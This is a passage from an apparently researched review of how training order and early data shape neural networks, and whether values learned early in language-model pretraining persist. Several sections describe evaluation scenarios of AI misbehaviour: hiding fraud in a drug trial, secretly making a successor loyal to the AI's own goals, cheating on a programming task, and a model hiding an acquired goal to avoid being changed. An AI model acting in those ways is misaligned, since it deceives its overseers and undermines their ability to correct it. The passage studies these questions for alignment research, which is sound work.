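In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) found critical periods in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network can compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. The extra layers do change how the network learns.

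In their first model, two pathways receive the same input, rather like two eyes, and the network adds their outputs. Suppose the outputs must add up to $S$ for some feature, and let $a$ and $b$ be the contributions of pathways A and B. If every layer within a pathway starts equally strong, $a$ grows at a rate proportional to

$$a^{\,2-2/D}\,(S-a-b)$$

where $D$ is the number of layers, and $b$ follows the same rule. The bracket is the remaining error, which both pathways share. With two or more layers, the first factor makes the stronger pathway learn faster.

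Blocking B for a short time gives A a head start. Suppose that when B reopens, A contributes 0.02 and B contributes 0.01 towards a target of 1. The equation then gives these final shares:

| Layers in each pathway | A's share of the feature |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 94% |

Learning stops when the two contributions add up to 1, however unequal they are. This resembles gradient starvation. Unlike in the linearised theory, though, order can affect the final result, because any split that adds up to 1 is equally good and the head start helps determine which one the network reaches.

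Kleinman and colleagues confirmed this by training a network with four layers in each pathway. When they blocked B for the first 150 epochs, A learned every feature. Blocking B in the middle of training affected only the features the network hadn't yet learned, and blocking it late had a negligible effect. In another run, they blocked B early and permanently removed one feature from A. B then learned only that feature. This matches a 1972 animal experiment in which an eye that had been covered early developed vision only in the area where the other eye was damaged.

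All these networks still produced the same outputs, but the early deficit changed which pathway produced them. Kleinman and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments with ordinary, nonlinear networks that combined two sources of input, early deficits affected both internal representations and behaviour. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes this kind of competition from a general loss of plasticity, because one part of the network compensates for a deficit in the other.

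### When later data leaves several solutions

In the second model, which has no competing sources, a network sees some of the numbers in a 100-by-100 table and has to fill in the rest. The table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to generate it, so a table of lower rank is simpler. Kleinman and colleagues trained networks first on a table of rank 10 and then on a different table of rank 5, showing them 2,000 of each table's 10,000 entries.

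A three-layer network that had trained long enough on a rank-10 table filled in a second table badly, even with another 30,000 epochs of training. It could fit the second table's visible entries using patterns left over from the first, so it never found the simpler solution. Training first on a rank-2 table did no harm. Training first on a rank-10 table was also harmless if the network saw 3,000 or 4,000 entries of each table, because the second table's entries then ruled out many more wrong solutions.

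This explanation is easier to apply to values than the blur experiments are. Rewards often fit several goals equally well, so an early value could determine which goal the agent keeps. Brown and Young's maze agents kept their preference for blue diamonds through a second stage that contained none. Under this explanation, the preference should fade if the second stage includes enough mazes where acting on it reduces the agent's reward. That prediction assumes, as the model does, that the agent can't avoid those mazes.

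### Early data and the size of the network

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, asked whether larger networks are less affected by what they learn first. They use "primacy bias" for any harm that early data does to later learning, which is broader than Nikishin's use of the term. Their measure, primacy sensitivity, compares two networks with $N$ parameters:

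$$\Delta_{\text{prim}}(N) = \lim_{t \to \infty}\left[\ell\big(\theta_{\text{ood}}^{(N)}(t)\big) - \ell\big(\theta_{\text{tgt}}^{(N)}(t)\big)\right]$$

The function $\ell$ is the error on the target task after $t$ steps. The network with parameters $\theta_{\text{tgt}}$ trains on the target task from the start, and the one with parameters $\theta_{\text{ood}}$ trains on something else first. Both then go through the same second stage. A positive result means starting on something else did lasting harm. In practice, the researchers stop when performance on the target task levels off.

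The first experiments used small networks that classify pictures of digits, clothes or Japanese characters. For the first 30,000 updates, one network in each pair trained on the correct labels and the other on random ones. Both then trained for 120,000 updates, three quarters of them with correct labels and one quarter with a new set of random labels. The narrowest networks ended up much less accurate if they had started with random labels. The difference almost disappeared in wide enough networks.

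By the end, the networks had mostly forgotten the original random labels, but in the small networks the early training on those labels still affected later learning. A developer who checked only whether such a network still produced the labels would wrongly conclude that the early training no longer mattered.

Harwani and Zheng suggest that small networks have to reuse units already committed to the early task, while large ones can use others. The overlap between the most active units after each stage generally shrank as networks grew, and so did the harm. But among only the very most active units, the overlap rose again in larger networks, so this evidence for the explanation is incomplete.

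Plantinga and colleagues found that early training can leave hidden traces that help a model relearn what it has lost. They trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched to another, to imitate children adopted from abroad. A model that moved from German to French soon did almost no better at German than if it had been given scrambled sound. It scored 93.6% in French on a test of predicting the next piece of a word, and a model trained only on French scored 93.7%. Yet models that had lost their first language learned it again 14% faster than models that had never heard it. The advantage came mainly from the lowest layers. The traces were strongest after a moderate amount of early training and usually weakened slightly with more.

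If values leave similar traces, an agent could stop acting on an early value and still relearn it quickly if the old rewards returned. The speech models are only indirect evidence for this, because their traces were in low-level sound features.

### Language models up to a billion parameters

Harwani and Zheng next trained language models with about 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, each model trained on either English or one of four alternatives: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, every model trained on three parts English to one part of the alternative. At all three sizes, the models that started with an alternative were worse at predicting English at the end.

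The two groups were trained on different amounts of English, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of order. English made up 87.5% of training for the models that started with it and 37.5% for the others. Some of the gap could come from less training on English. The picture experiments have the same problem, but it is less severe because the target-first networks had only a third more training on the correct labels.

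The language models also trained only briefly. The largest trained on about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter, whereas the 32-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* model trained on more than 180 tokens per parameter in pretraining. Harwani and Zheng think the effect persists at a billion parameters because the models have limited capacity, but the models may instead have needed more training to learn English.

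Their remedy, called Exposure Therapy, mixes some of the later data into training from the beginning. At each step there was a 30% chance of replacing the normal batch with English text from a fixed tenth of the English data. This reduced the harm to English at every size and improved the models' average performance across English and the other material.

Again, the remedy changed the amount of English, raising its share of training from 37.5% to about 56%, much closer to the even split on which the researchers measured average performance. A fairer test would give both groups the same amount of English and vary only when it appears in training.

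The remedy also helped when English came first and the specialised material second, which is closer to normal practice. When the smallest models saw no English in the second half of training, it made little difference to learning code or mathematics but still helped with German and Finnish. Among small text classifiers, larger ones needed less early exposure. The approach may also be useful for values, but the timing of value-related data needs its own experiments.

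### Studies that find no critical period

People usually find a second language harder to learn after childhood, but adults rarely forget their first language completely. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) found neither pattern in language models with 125 million and 137 million parameters. Some models learned German or Finnish before English, and others learned both languages together from the start, with the same total amount of each.

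Models that learned English second were as good at it as models that learned both languages together, or slightly better. When models learned English first and training on it then stopped, they forgot almost all of it. Training on each language for eight times as long did not prevent this forgetting.

The researchers also created a critical period artificially. When training on the second language began, they penalized changes to weights that had been important for the first, using Fisher information to measure importance. The models then kept more of their first language and learned the second less well. A strong enough penalty almost completely prevented them from learning the second language.

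Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of their main result. They restarted the optimiser and the learning rate when the language changed, which may have made the models unusually adaptable. Pawlak's experiment suggests that such a restart can remove most of a critical period. Constantinescu and colleagues therefore show that language models trained in a common way needn't have a critical period, but not that language models never have one.

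Speech models give similar results. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) finds that HuBERT, a model that learns from unlabelled speech, generally distinguishes the sounds of a second language at least as well after more training on the first.

Order can still matter for what a language model learns. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), training on abstract data before ordinary text gave the largest improvement in later question answering. The same kind of training helped less when it came in the middle of language pretraining. When it came afterwards, it gave no improvement on average, even with the best learning rate tested. The early data prepared the model to learn from text, so its timing mattered even though it caused no deficit.

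### Do order effects shrink as models grow?

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested the effect of order with better controls than the English experiments had. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on the same 300 billion tokens in different orders. One order was random. The others sorted the text by the age at which people usually learn its words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of its verbs.

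The smallest models went through the same broad phases of training under all four orders, but the time they spent in each phase differed. Random order made training less stable in small models. The differences were smaller at 410 million parameters, and also at a billion, where the researchers compared only random order and verb variety.

Some individual skills depended more on order. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average, but gave no benefit at 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points. Elgaar and Amiri warn that sorting also changed when the models saw different kinds of source, so the effects may not come from the words themselves. The frequency order, for example, put much of the computer code early.

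A network can be made larger by adding layers or by widening them, and the two seem to have opposite effects. Critical periods became stronger with depth in both Achille's image classifiers and Kleinman's linear networks, while the harm from early random labels became weaker with width. Harwani and Zheng's language models all had seven layers and were scaled up only in width, so we can't tell from them what happens when a model also becomes deeper.

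Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues increased their models' depth and width together. Earlier training on other languages improved the learning of Vietnamese by more than 1.5% in their 314-million-parameter model, compared with 0.5% in a 53-million-parameter model.

Training order may therefore have little effect on skills in large models, but it could still affect behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Lu and colleagues found that order clearly affected refusals at a billion parameters, the size at which Elgaar and Amiri found only small differences in training stability. A large model has the capacity to learn both refusal and compliance, but that capacity does not determine which it will produce.

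## Early and late value training in language models

Several research groups have tested whether it matters when a language model first encounters text about values. They added such text from the start of pretraining, partway through, or only near the end, then gave every model the same post-training and compared the results. Pretraining text is fixed in advance and involves no reward, so these experiments provide evidence about timing but can't test the shard theory claim that existing motives steer later reinforcement.

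### Value reflections from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran the most detailed of these experiments. They wanted a model to learn a persona (a consistent speaker with particular values, traits and style) well before post-training turned it into an assistant. The persona's values came from a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, autonomy and the use of power. A second language model read the openings of web documents and wrote short first-person comments on them as someone who held those values.

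These comments, which the researchers call reflections, average 53 tokens. Minder and colleagues inserted one into each of about 51 million documents, a tenth of the training set. Half of this text came from documents a classifier rated harmful, and half from a random sample of the others. The reflections made up about 0.55% of the training tokens.

The main experiment used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. An early-start model trained on the reflections from the first token onwards. A late-only model trained on the same reflections only in midtraining, here meaning the final stretch of pretraining, when the learning rate falls to zero. A third model trained on them at both times. For comparison, one model had ordinary pretraining and another trained without the harmful documents. According to Minder and colleagues, the early-start and late-only models were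 trained to predict exactly the same set of tokens.

The researchers used 678 questions to test how well the models followed the constitution. Each question describes a realistic situation and offers four actions, only one of which is consistent with the constitution, which the models did not see. The two models that had read reflections from the start scored highest, and their lead was clearest on the 217 hardest questions. Adding reflections only in midtraining made little difference.

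A second test used moral dilemmas that neither the reflections nor the post-training had targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report the fraud, or hide it so that patients keep getting the drug. The early-start model chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late-only model and about 18 points less often than the ordinary model. Late reflections alone therefore made little difference on this test.

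Each choice also favours one value over another, such as truthfulness over care. The researchers used these choices to rank 16 values for each model. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest in the two models with early reflections, while learning and creativity ranked highest in the other three.

The rankings are better evidence about values than refusal rates, because they draw on choices across many situations that training did not cover. But the models were too small to answer such questions reliably in their own words, and often hedged or refused, so the researchers compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer letters. They rotated the order of the options because the models strongly favoured whichever came first. It is unknown whether the same preferences would guide a model through a long task.

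Starting early helped much less in a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The early-start model led the late-only one by about 4 points on the dilemmas, compared with 19 in the larger experiment, and by about 7 points on the hardest constitution questions, compared with 14. On the full set of constitution questions, the lead was about the same in both experiments. Minder and colleagues conclude that small experiments may underestimate the effect of early exposure.

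That reading is plausible, but it rests on two model sizes. The larger experiment also used five times as much text and about five times as many reflections, so model size may not explain the difference. Harwani and Zheng found the opposite trend in image classifiers, where early training on random labels did less harm to wider networks. Both results could hold, since a large model may have enough capacity to recover from useless early data and also be better at drawing general lessons from useful early data.

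All three models with reflections were better than the other two at resisting attempts to get harmful answers, and the late-only model did at least as well as the early-start one. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure strengthens the refusals a model learns in post-training. This fits the results of Lu and colleagues, whose models kept more of their refusals when safety text came last. When Minder and colleagues disabled refusals inside their models, the early-start model became much easier to misuse but kept its lead on the constitution questions and dilemmas. A model's readiness to refuse and its preferences between outcomes thus seem to be partly separate, and timing affects them differently.

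### Dependence on post-training

The early-start model's advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when post-training matched the persona from pretraining. In the standard set-up, all models trained on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant's answers expressed the constitution's values. Another set-up used the same user questions with their original answers, which came from other sources. The matched answers reduced risky choices much more in the early-start model than in the ordinary one. With the original answers, the values from pretraining hardly showed in the dilemmas. Matching mattered much less for constitution following and refusals.

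Minder and colleagues hold that pretraining gives a model many personas and that post-training determines which of them the assistant takes on. They call this persona binding. If so, a value could be present in a model after pretraining and still have little influence on the assistant's decisions.

The assistant's answers often cite articles of the constitution by number. To test the idea, the researchers took each of five articles in turn, deleted every post-training conversation that cited it, and trained the models on the rest. The early-start model still cited the missing articles, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the ordinary model never did. The early-start model never cited one of the five, which had rarely come up in pretraining. Some of what it learned in pretraining therefore reached the assistant without being taught again, though citing an article doesn't show that the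 model would act on it.

The proportion of safety examples in post-training mattered less. The researchers varied it from none to 60%, and the models with early reflections scored better on both value tests at every proportion. They also trained the finished models on 60,000 further examples about chemistry. This weakened constitution following and increased risky choices in every model, but those with early reflections still did better. Because the chemistry examples don't teach a competing value, this result shows how well the models resist forgetting, not whether later training can reverse their values.

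Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied what happens when post-training examples fit more than one motive. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. In midtraining, they trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on text about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest.

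When the researchers later made the two motives conflict, a 110-billion-parameter model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, while its counterpart chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Since the examples were the same, midtraining must have determined which motive each model learned from them. Kleinman's linear networks behaved similarly when their second table allowed several solutions.

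The effect was fragile. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A model trained on text about a value can therefore retain knowledge of that value after the value stops controlling its choices.

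The post-training method also mattered. In a 26-billion-parameter model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when the model then learned by imitating examples, but by only 8 points when it learned by reinforcement without writing out its reasoning. Baines and colleagues introduced the charter only in midtraining, so their results don't show whether a model that had read about it from the start would have retained it better. They also trained only one model for most conditions.

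### Early exposure or long exposure?

In Minder and colleagues' experiment, "from token zero" means throughout pretraining. The early-start model was trained on reflections until the end, with about a tenth of them in the final stretch. The experiment therefore compares long exposure with late exposure, and it includes no model that was trained on reflections only early in pretraining. If such a model kept its values through hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text, that would be much stronger evidence that early training has a lasting effect.

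The learning rate was also constant for most of pretraining and then fell steadily to zero, so on average it was about half as high when the late-only model trained on a reflection as when the early-start model did. The late-only model also had fewer updates to learn from the reflections, about 73,000 compared with 254,000. Pawlak's image classifiers recovered from most of the effects of early blur once he reset the learning rate, so late reflections might also have worked better with a higher learning rate.

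The model trained on the reflections both early and late went through the same final stage as the late-only model and still did well on both value tests. This rules out the explanation that the final stage erases values a model already has. It doesn't show whether a final stage with larger updates could have instilled those values.

The models also differed in how they learned from each reflection. The early-start model learned to predict a document and its reflection together, while the late-only model had learned to predict the document long before and used it only as context in midtraining. This separation could explain part of the late-only model's poor result. In one small-scale test, Minder and colleagues included the reflections from the start of training but did not train the model to predict the harmful documents around them. That model followed the constitution hardly better than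 one with ordinary pretraining.

The wording of the reflections also mattered in these small-scale tests. Models trained on third-person comments or plain summaries also followed the constitution only about as well as models with ordinary pretraining. Early text about a value evidently isn't enough by itself, and a model seems to need examples of a speaker who holds the value.

An order-swap test could separate the effects of early exposure from those of long exposure. Two models would train on the same documents and reflections at the same learning rate, one in the first tenth of pretraining and the other in a later tenth. Both would then train on the same long stretch of ordinary text before post-training.

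### Text about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about misbehaving AI systems makes it more likely to misbehave. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, with 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most mentions of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

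The researchers then asked the models what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 situations, with one acceptable and one misaligned option for each. One question concerns an AI that is designing its successor and could secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The artificial documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which the researchers had based on articles. They held back the other 1,503, based on textbooks, to see whether any effect would generalise. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned option this often:

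| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad choices | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good choices | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones, and only the good ones changed the answers to the textbook questions. The good examples also worked better than removing all text about AI.

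All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, on about 4 billion tokens, followed by preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option on 34% of the article questions, and the model with extra good examples on 9%. The gap was 36 points before post-training and 25 after, so about two thirds of it remained. The comparison is rough because the earlier measurement used a different prompt.

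After post-training, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour chose misaligned options less often than the ordinary model, which simple lock-in would not predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on text about bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Early text can thus have a lasting effect opposite to the behaviour it describes.

The gap that remained after post-training is also weaker evidence than it looks, because little of the post-training data conflicted with the good examples. The safety data in that stage mostly trained the models to refuse requests for dangerous or toxic material, while the test questions were about deception, power and self-preservation.

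Tice and colleagues also tested late exposure. One version of the model read 500 million tokens of good examples only in midtraining. Another read the same amount in a short extra stage after midtraining, which made up about the last 1% of its training before post-training. Before post-training, later examples had the larger effect. Afterwards, the model that had read good examples throughout chose misaligned options 13.2% of the time, and the model that had read them only in the extra stage did so 15.2% of the time. (The first figure is higher than the 9% above, probably because this comparison left out the prompt asking for good behaviour.)

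A difference of two points is small, especially since the model exposed early had read about ten times as many artificial tokens. Late exposure still produced most of the benefit. With only one training run per version, it isn't clear that starting early was better at all.

This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, who found that late reflections had almost no effect on moral dilemmas. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement, because Tice and colleagues raised it again at the start of midtraining. The texts were also very different. Tice and colleagues' documents showed AI systems making the kind of choice being tested, whereas the reflections were comments on ordinary web pages and never mentioned the dilemmas. Perhaps a model can quickly learn what an AI should do in a familiar kind of situation but needs longer exposure to change its general priorities, though neither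 study tests this directly.

Tice and colleagues also suggest that if pretraining gives a model roughly the intended values, the model is less likely to acquire another goal during post-training and hide it to avoid being changed. This resembles Turner's idea that an agent protects the values it has when it comes to understand its training. Their experiment doesn't test this suggestion, because it didn't include reinforcement learning on the models' own answers.

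### Safety data with different starting points

Minder and Tice compared adding text throughout pretraining with adding it near the end. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also tried starting points in between. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and, in some runs, a tag that marks harmful passages.

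The best starting point depended on how the researchers used and tested the model:

| Test | Safest starting point |
|---|---|
| After pretraining, ordinary text generation | 20% or 60% |
| After instruction training, ordinary text generation | 20% or 60% |
| After further training on mathematics, ordinary text generation | about 20% |
| Generation that avoids text likely to earn the harmful tag | 0% |

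The last method relies on the model's own predictions of the tag, so it is unsurprising that an early start helps there. A model that has seen the tag since the beginning has had more practice at predicting it. Early safety data also made it easier for a simple classifier to tell harmful text from safe text using the model's activations. Yet the models that separated the two most cleanly were not always the safest under ordinary generation, so a model can recognise harmful text without being disposed to avoid harm.

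Under ordinary generation, the models that started at 0% or 20% complied with slightly more harmless requests than the others, so starting early didn't make them needlessly cautious.

A later start also means less safety data. Models train on the safety mixture for all 600 billion tokens if it starts at 0% of training, 480 billion if it starts at 20%, and 240 billion if it starts at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing itself must matter because more safety data did not consistently produce safer models. That argument is incomplete because a moderate amount of safety data could be best whenever it is introduced, for example if too many rewritten pages leave too little room for other text. Researchers could check by giving every model the same total amount of safety data and changing only the starting point and the density.

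Before the models saw any safety data, they trained on text from which the researchers had removed harmful material. Even a model that first saw safety data 60% of the way through pretraining had not learned from the unfiltered web before then. The experiment therefore shows that safety training can benefit from training on harmless general text first, but it can't show whether late safety data would correct bad values that a model had already formed.

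Most of the tests measured whether the models complied with harmful requests. As in Minder's experiment, this behaviour did not require exposure from the first token. But the mathematics results suggest that waiting too long has a drawback, because the advantage of a 60% start under ordinary generation did not clearly last through further training.

### What makes early learning last

Studies of skills and subject knowledge control the amount of data more carefully, although they don't measure values. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) mixed specialist text on music, chemistry or mathematical proofs into the pretraining of models with a billion parameters, then fine-tuned each model on the same text. Compared with models given the text only in fine-tuning, these models had 0.8% to 2.0% lower prediction error on the subject and lost less general knowledge.

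When the researchers had only 30 million tokens of music, they got better results by adding it in the last tenth of pretraining than by including it from the start. Over a full run, the model would have read the same small collection so many times that it overfitted. A small set of documents about values could cause the same problem, since developers would have to repeat it often to spread it over trillions of tokens.

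In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of data constant by training each model once on a collection of music text. They trained some models on all of it after pretraining, mixed all of it into pretraining for others, and split it between the two stages for the rest. They then fine-tuned every model on chemistry and measured how well it still predicted music text.

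Models that received all their music data after pretraining were best at predicting music at first, but forgot more of it during the chemistry stage. Those that received more of the music data during pretraining started out worse but retained more. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained every model on music after pretraining until it stopped improving. The models then predicted music about equally well before the chemistry stage, but those with early exposure still forgot less during it. Lu's refusal experiments showed the same kind of delayed difference.

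In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that safety judgements lasted better when models learned them in both pretraining and post-training than in post-training alone.

Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer linear network that learns three tasks in turn: general text, the target subject and a later subject. Some of the network's features serve all three tasks, and others are useful only for the target subject. Suppose one of these specialised features has strength $\beta$ in the target task. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the early data comes from that task, the feature's effective strength during pretraining is

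$$\alpha\beta$$

The network learns strong features first, so it acquires this one only if $\alpha\beta$ is above a threshold. A large $\beta$ can make up for a small $\alpha$, so a little early data may be enough. With no early data the strength is zero, and in this model a feature that is still at zero when pretraining ends stays at zero. The network then has to learn the target subject by altering features it shares with other tasks. Later training on another subject changes those shared features again, and the network forgets the target subject. That training doesn't change a specialised feature, because the later subject never uses it.

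Real networks can form new features after pretraining, so the difference is unlikely to be this sharp. But if values work in a similar way, early exposure would protect them only from unrelated training. For example, training on chemistry would not affect a specialised honesty feature, but training that rewarded dishonest answers would use that feature directly and could weaken it, however early the model had learned it.

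## Whether later training can overturn earlier values

Few experiments train a model directly against a value it learned earlier. Post-training offers some evidence, because developers often teach a model one pattern of answers by imitation and then train it again by another method.

### Opinions formed in supervised fine-tuning

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions that language models expressed during post-training. At regular points, each model answered 550 questions five times each, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers averaged these judgements into a probability for each stance, and they call the three probabilities the model's "value" on that topic. This is a narrower use of the word,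 since the opinions a model expresses need not steer what it does.

They used two measures of change. Drift magnitude is the change in the probability of a stance $s$ on a topic $T$ between two points in training, $t$ and $t'$:

$$M_s = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

Drift time is the fraction of a training stage that passes before this probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point in that stage.

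Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, some on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and others on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The change may have been even faster than that, because they saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps, about 8% of the run. Training on Alpaca raised the same model's neutrality by 0.01 and its support for immigration by 0.15.

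These opinions reflected the training data, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals to take a side, so much of the apparent moderation may be a habit of avoiding the subject.

The researchers then gave the models preference training on two widely used public datasets, comparing DPO, a variant called SimPO, and PPO with a learned reward. They describe the resulting drift as minimal, but their figures are more mixed. On one of the datasets, changes across three topics and all three methods ranged from zero to 0.27. The largest was in support for climate action, which rose by 0.27 under SimPO and 0.20 under PPO. On abortion, no probability moved by more than 0.13. Preference training therefore moved opinions less than the 0.38 shift in fine-tuning, though on some topics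 the difference was not large.

Much larger models show a similar pattern. In a 2026 post, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the released ones, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two groups scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and a programming task that allowed cheating. The team had not expected this, and warned that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The comparison also doesn't show whether, or how strongly, the later stages pushed against what the models had learned in fine-tuning.

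### When the preferred answers express another opinion

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the preference data had changed the models' stances little because the answers being compared were too similar. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style, such as length or tone. To test this, they had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones.

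With this wider gap, DPO greatly changed the models' opinions. The table shows how much it raised the probability of the preferred stance in two models already trained on WildChat.

| Topic | Llama, support preferred | Llama, opposition preferred | Qwen, support preferred | Qwen, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
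| Climate action | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Death penalty | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

After fine-tuning on about 256,000 conversations, the Llama model was almost entirely neutral on abortion. Training on fewer than 10,000 pairs of answers was enough to move it toward either support or opposition. Its neutrality had survived ordinary preference training because that training pushed the model only slightly away from it, not because the earlier fine-tuning had locked it in.

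Still, the later training worked better in one direction than the other. The Qwen model moved 0.56 towards supporting immigration but only 0.16 towards opposing it. Training it to oppose climate action mostly turned support into neutrality. Both models moved more easily against the death penalty than in favour of it. Bhatia and colleagues explain that DPO compares the model with its own earlier version, so it reinforces an existing leaning more readily than it reverses one. This could be inertia from earlier training, but the experiment doesn't show which stage produced it. WildChat mostly taught neutrality and Alpaca mostly taught support, so no model began with a stage that taught opposition.

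PPO and SimPO changed the models' values much less. On immigration, SimPO moved the Llama model 0.15 towards support and 0.02 towards opposition, while PPO moved it 0.00 towards support and 0.08 towards opposition. The researchers attribute these small changes to how the methods work. PPO penalises departures from the earlier model, and weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. SimPO has much less effect once the preferred answer is sufficiently more likely than the rejected one.

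But DPO also had a learning rate 20 times higher than the other two methods, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because SimPO sometimes moved opinions more than DPO did on the ordinary preference data, despite its lower learning rate.

### A pull towards pretraining

Another argument for persistence is that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so the model tends to return to its pretraining behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They divide it into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, a fine-tuned model's quick return to that behaviour when later training works against the fine-tuning.

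Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing data. A model with limited capacity compresses its training data best overall if it gives priority to the largest dataset. Suppose a model has learned from a large set $D_1$ and a small set $D_2$, and a few examples of something else are then added. Under certain assumptions about the data, Ji and colleagues proved that the model's fit to $D_2$ worsens faster than its fit to $D_1$ by a factor of roughly

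$$k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

If pretraining used a thousand times as much text as alignment training, a small disturbance would damage the alignment about a thousand times as much as it damaged what the model learned in pretraining. Similarly, when two springs are joined end to end, the softer one stretches further under the same force.

This theorem does not take the order of training into account, because it describes a model trained on all the datasets together. Pretraining has the most influence because its dataset is large, and it would have just as much if it came last. The theorem therefore supports the claim that pretraining has a lasting influence, but not the claim that early training has a special influence.

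To test whether models resist later training, Ji and colleagues saved a model after each third of a fine-tuning run. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and vice versa. Training the later version on the earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of versions. Some differences were clear, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but others were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The lower loss may only mean that the earlier version's answers were more predictable, because loss depends on how varied the text is as well as on how far the model has to change.

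The rebound test comes closer to testing reversal. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers to risky questions, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They ran a parallel experiment with positive and negative film reviews. Models with more safe training were safer at first, but the unsafe examples made them lose that safety faster and left them less safe than models with less safe training. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models were close to their pretraining behaviour. The initial fall was steeper in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It was also steeper in a small model when it had more pretraining, across a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

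So a few hundred examples could undo the effect of training on thousands. This is strong evidence that what a model learns in fine-tuning is not locked in. It is weaker evidence that models are pulled back towards their pretraining, because unsafe examples would teach unsafe answers even without such a pull. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that cost kept them from testing elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

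### Rebound without a memory of pretraining

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers a different explanation of rebound. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers in the new data, which necessarily lowers the probability of the model's current answers. The more a model concentrates on a few answers, the more strongly new data lowers their probability.

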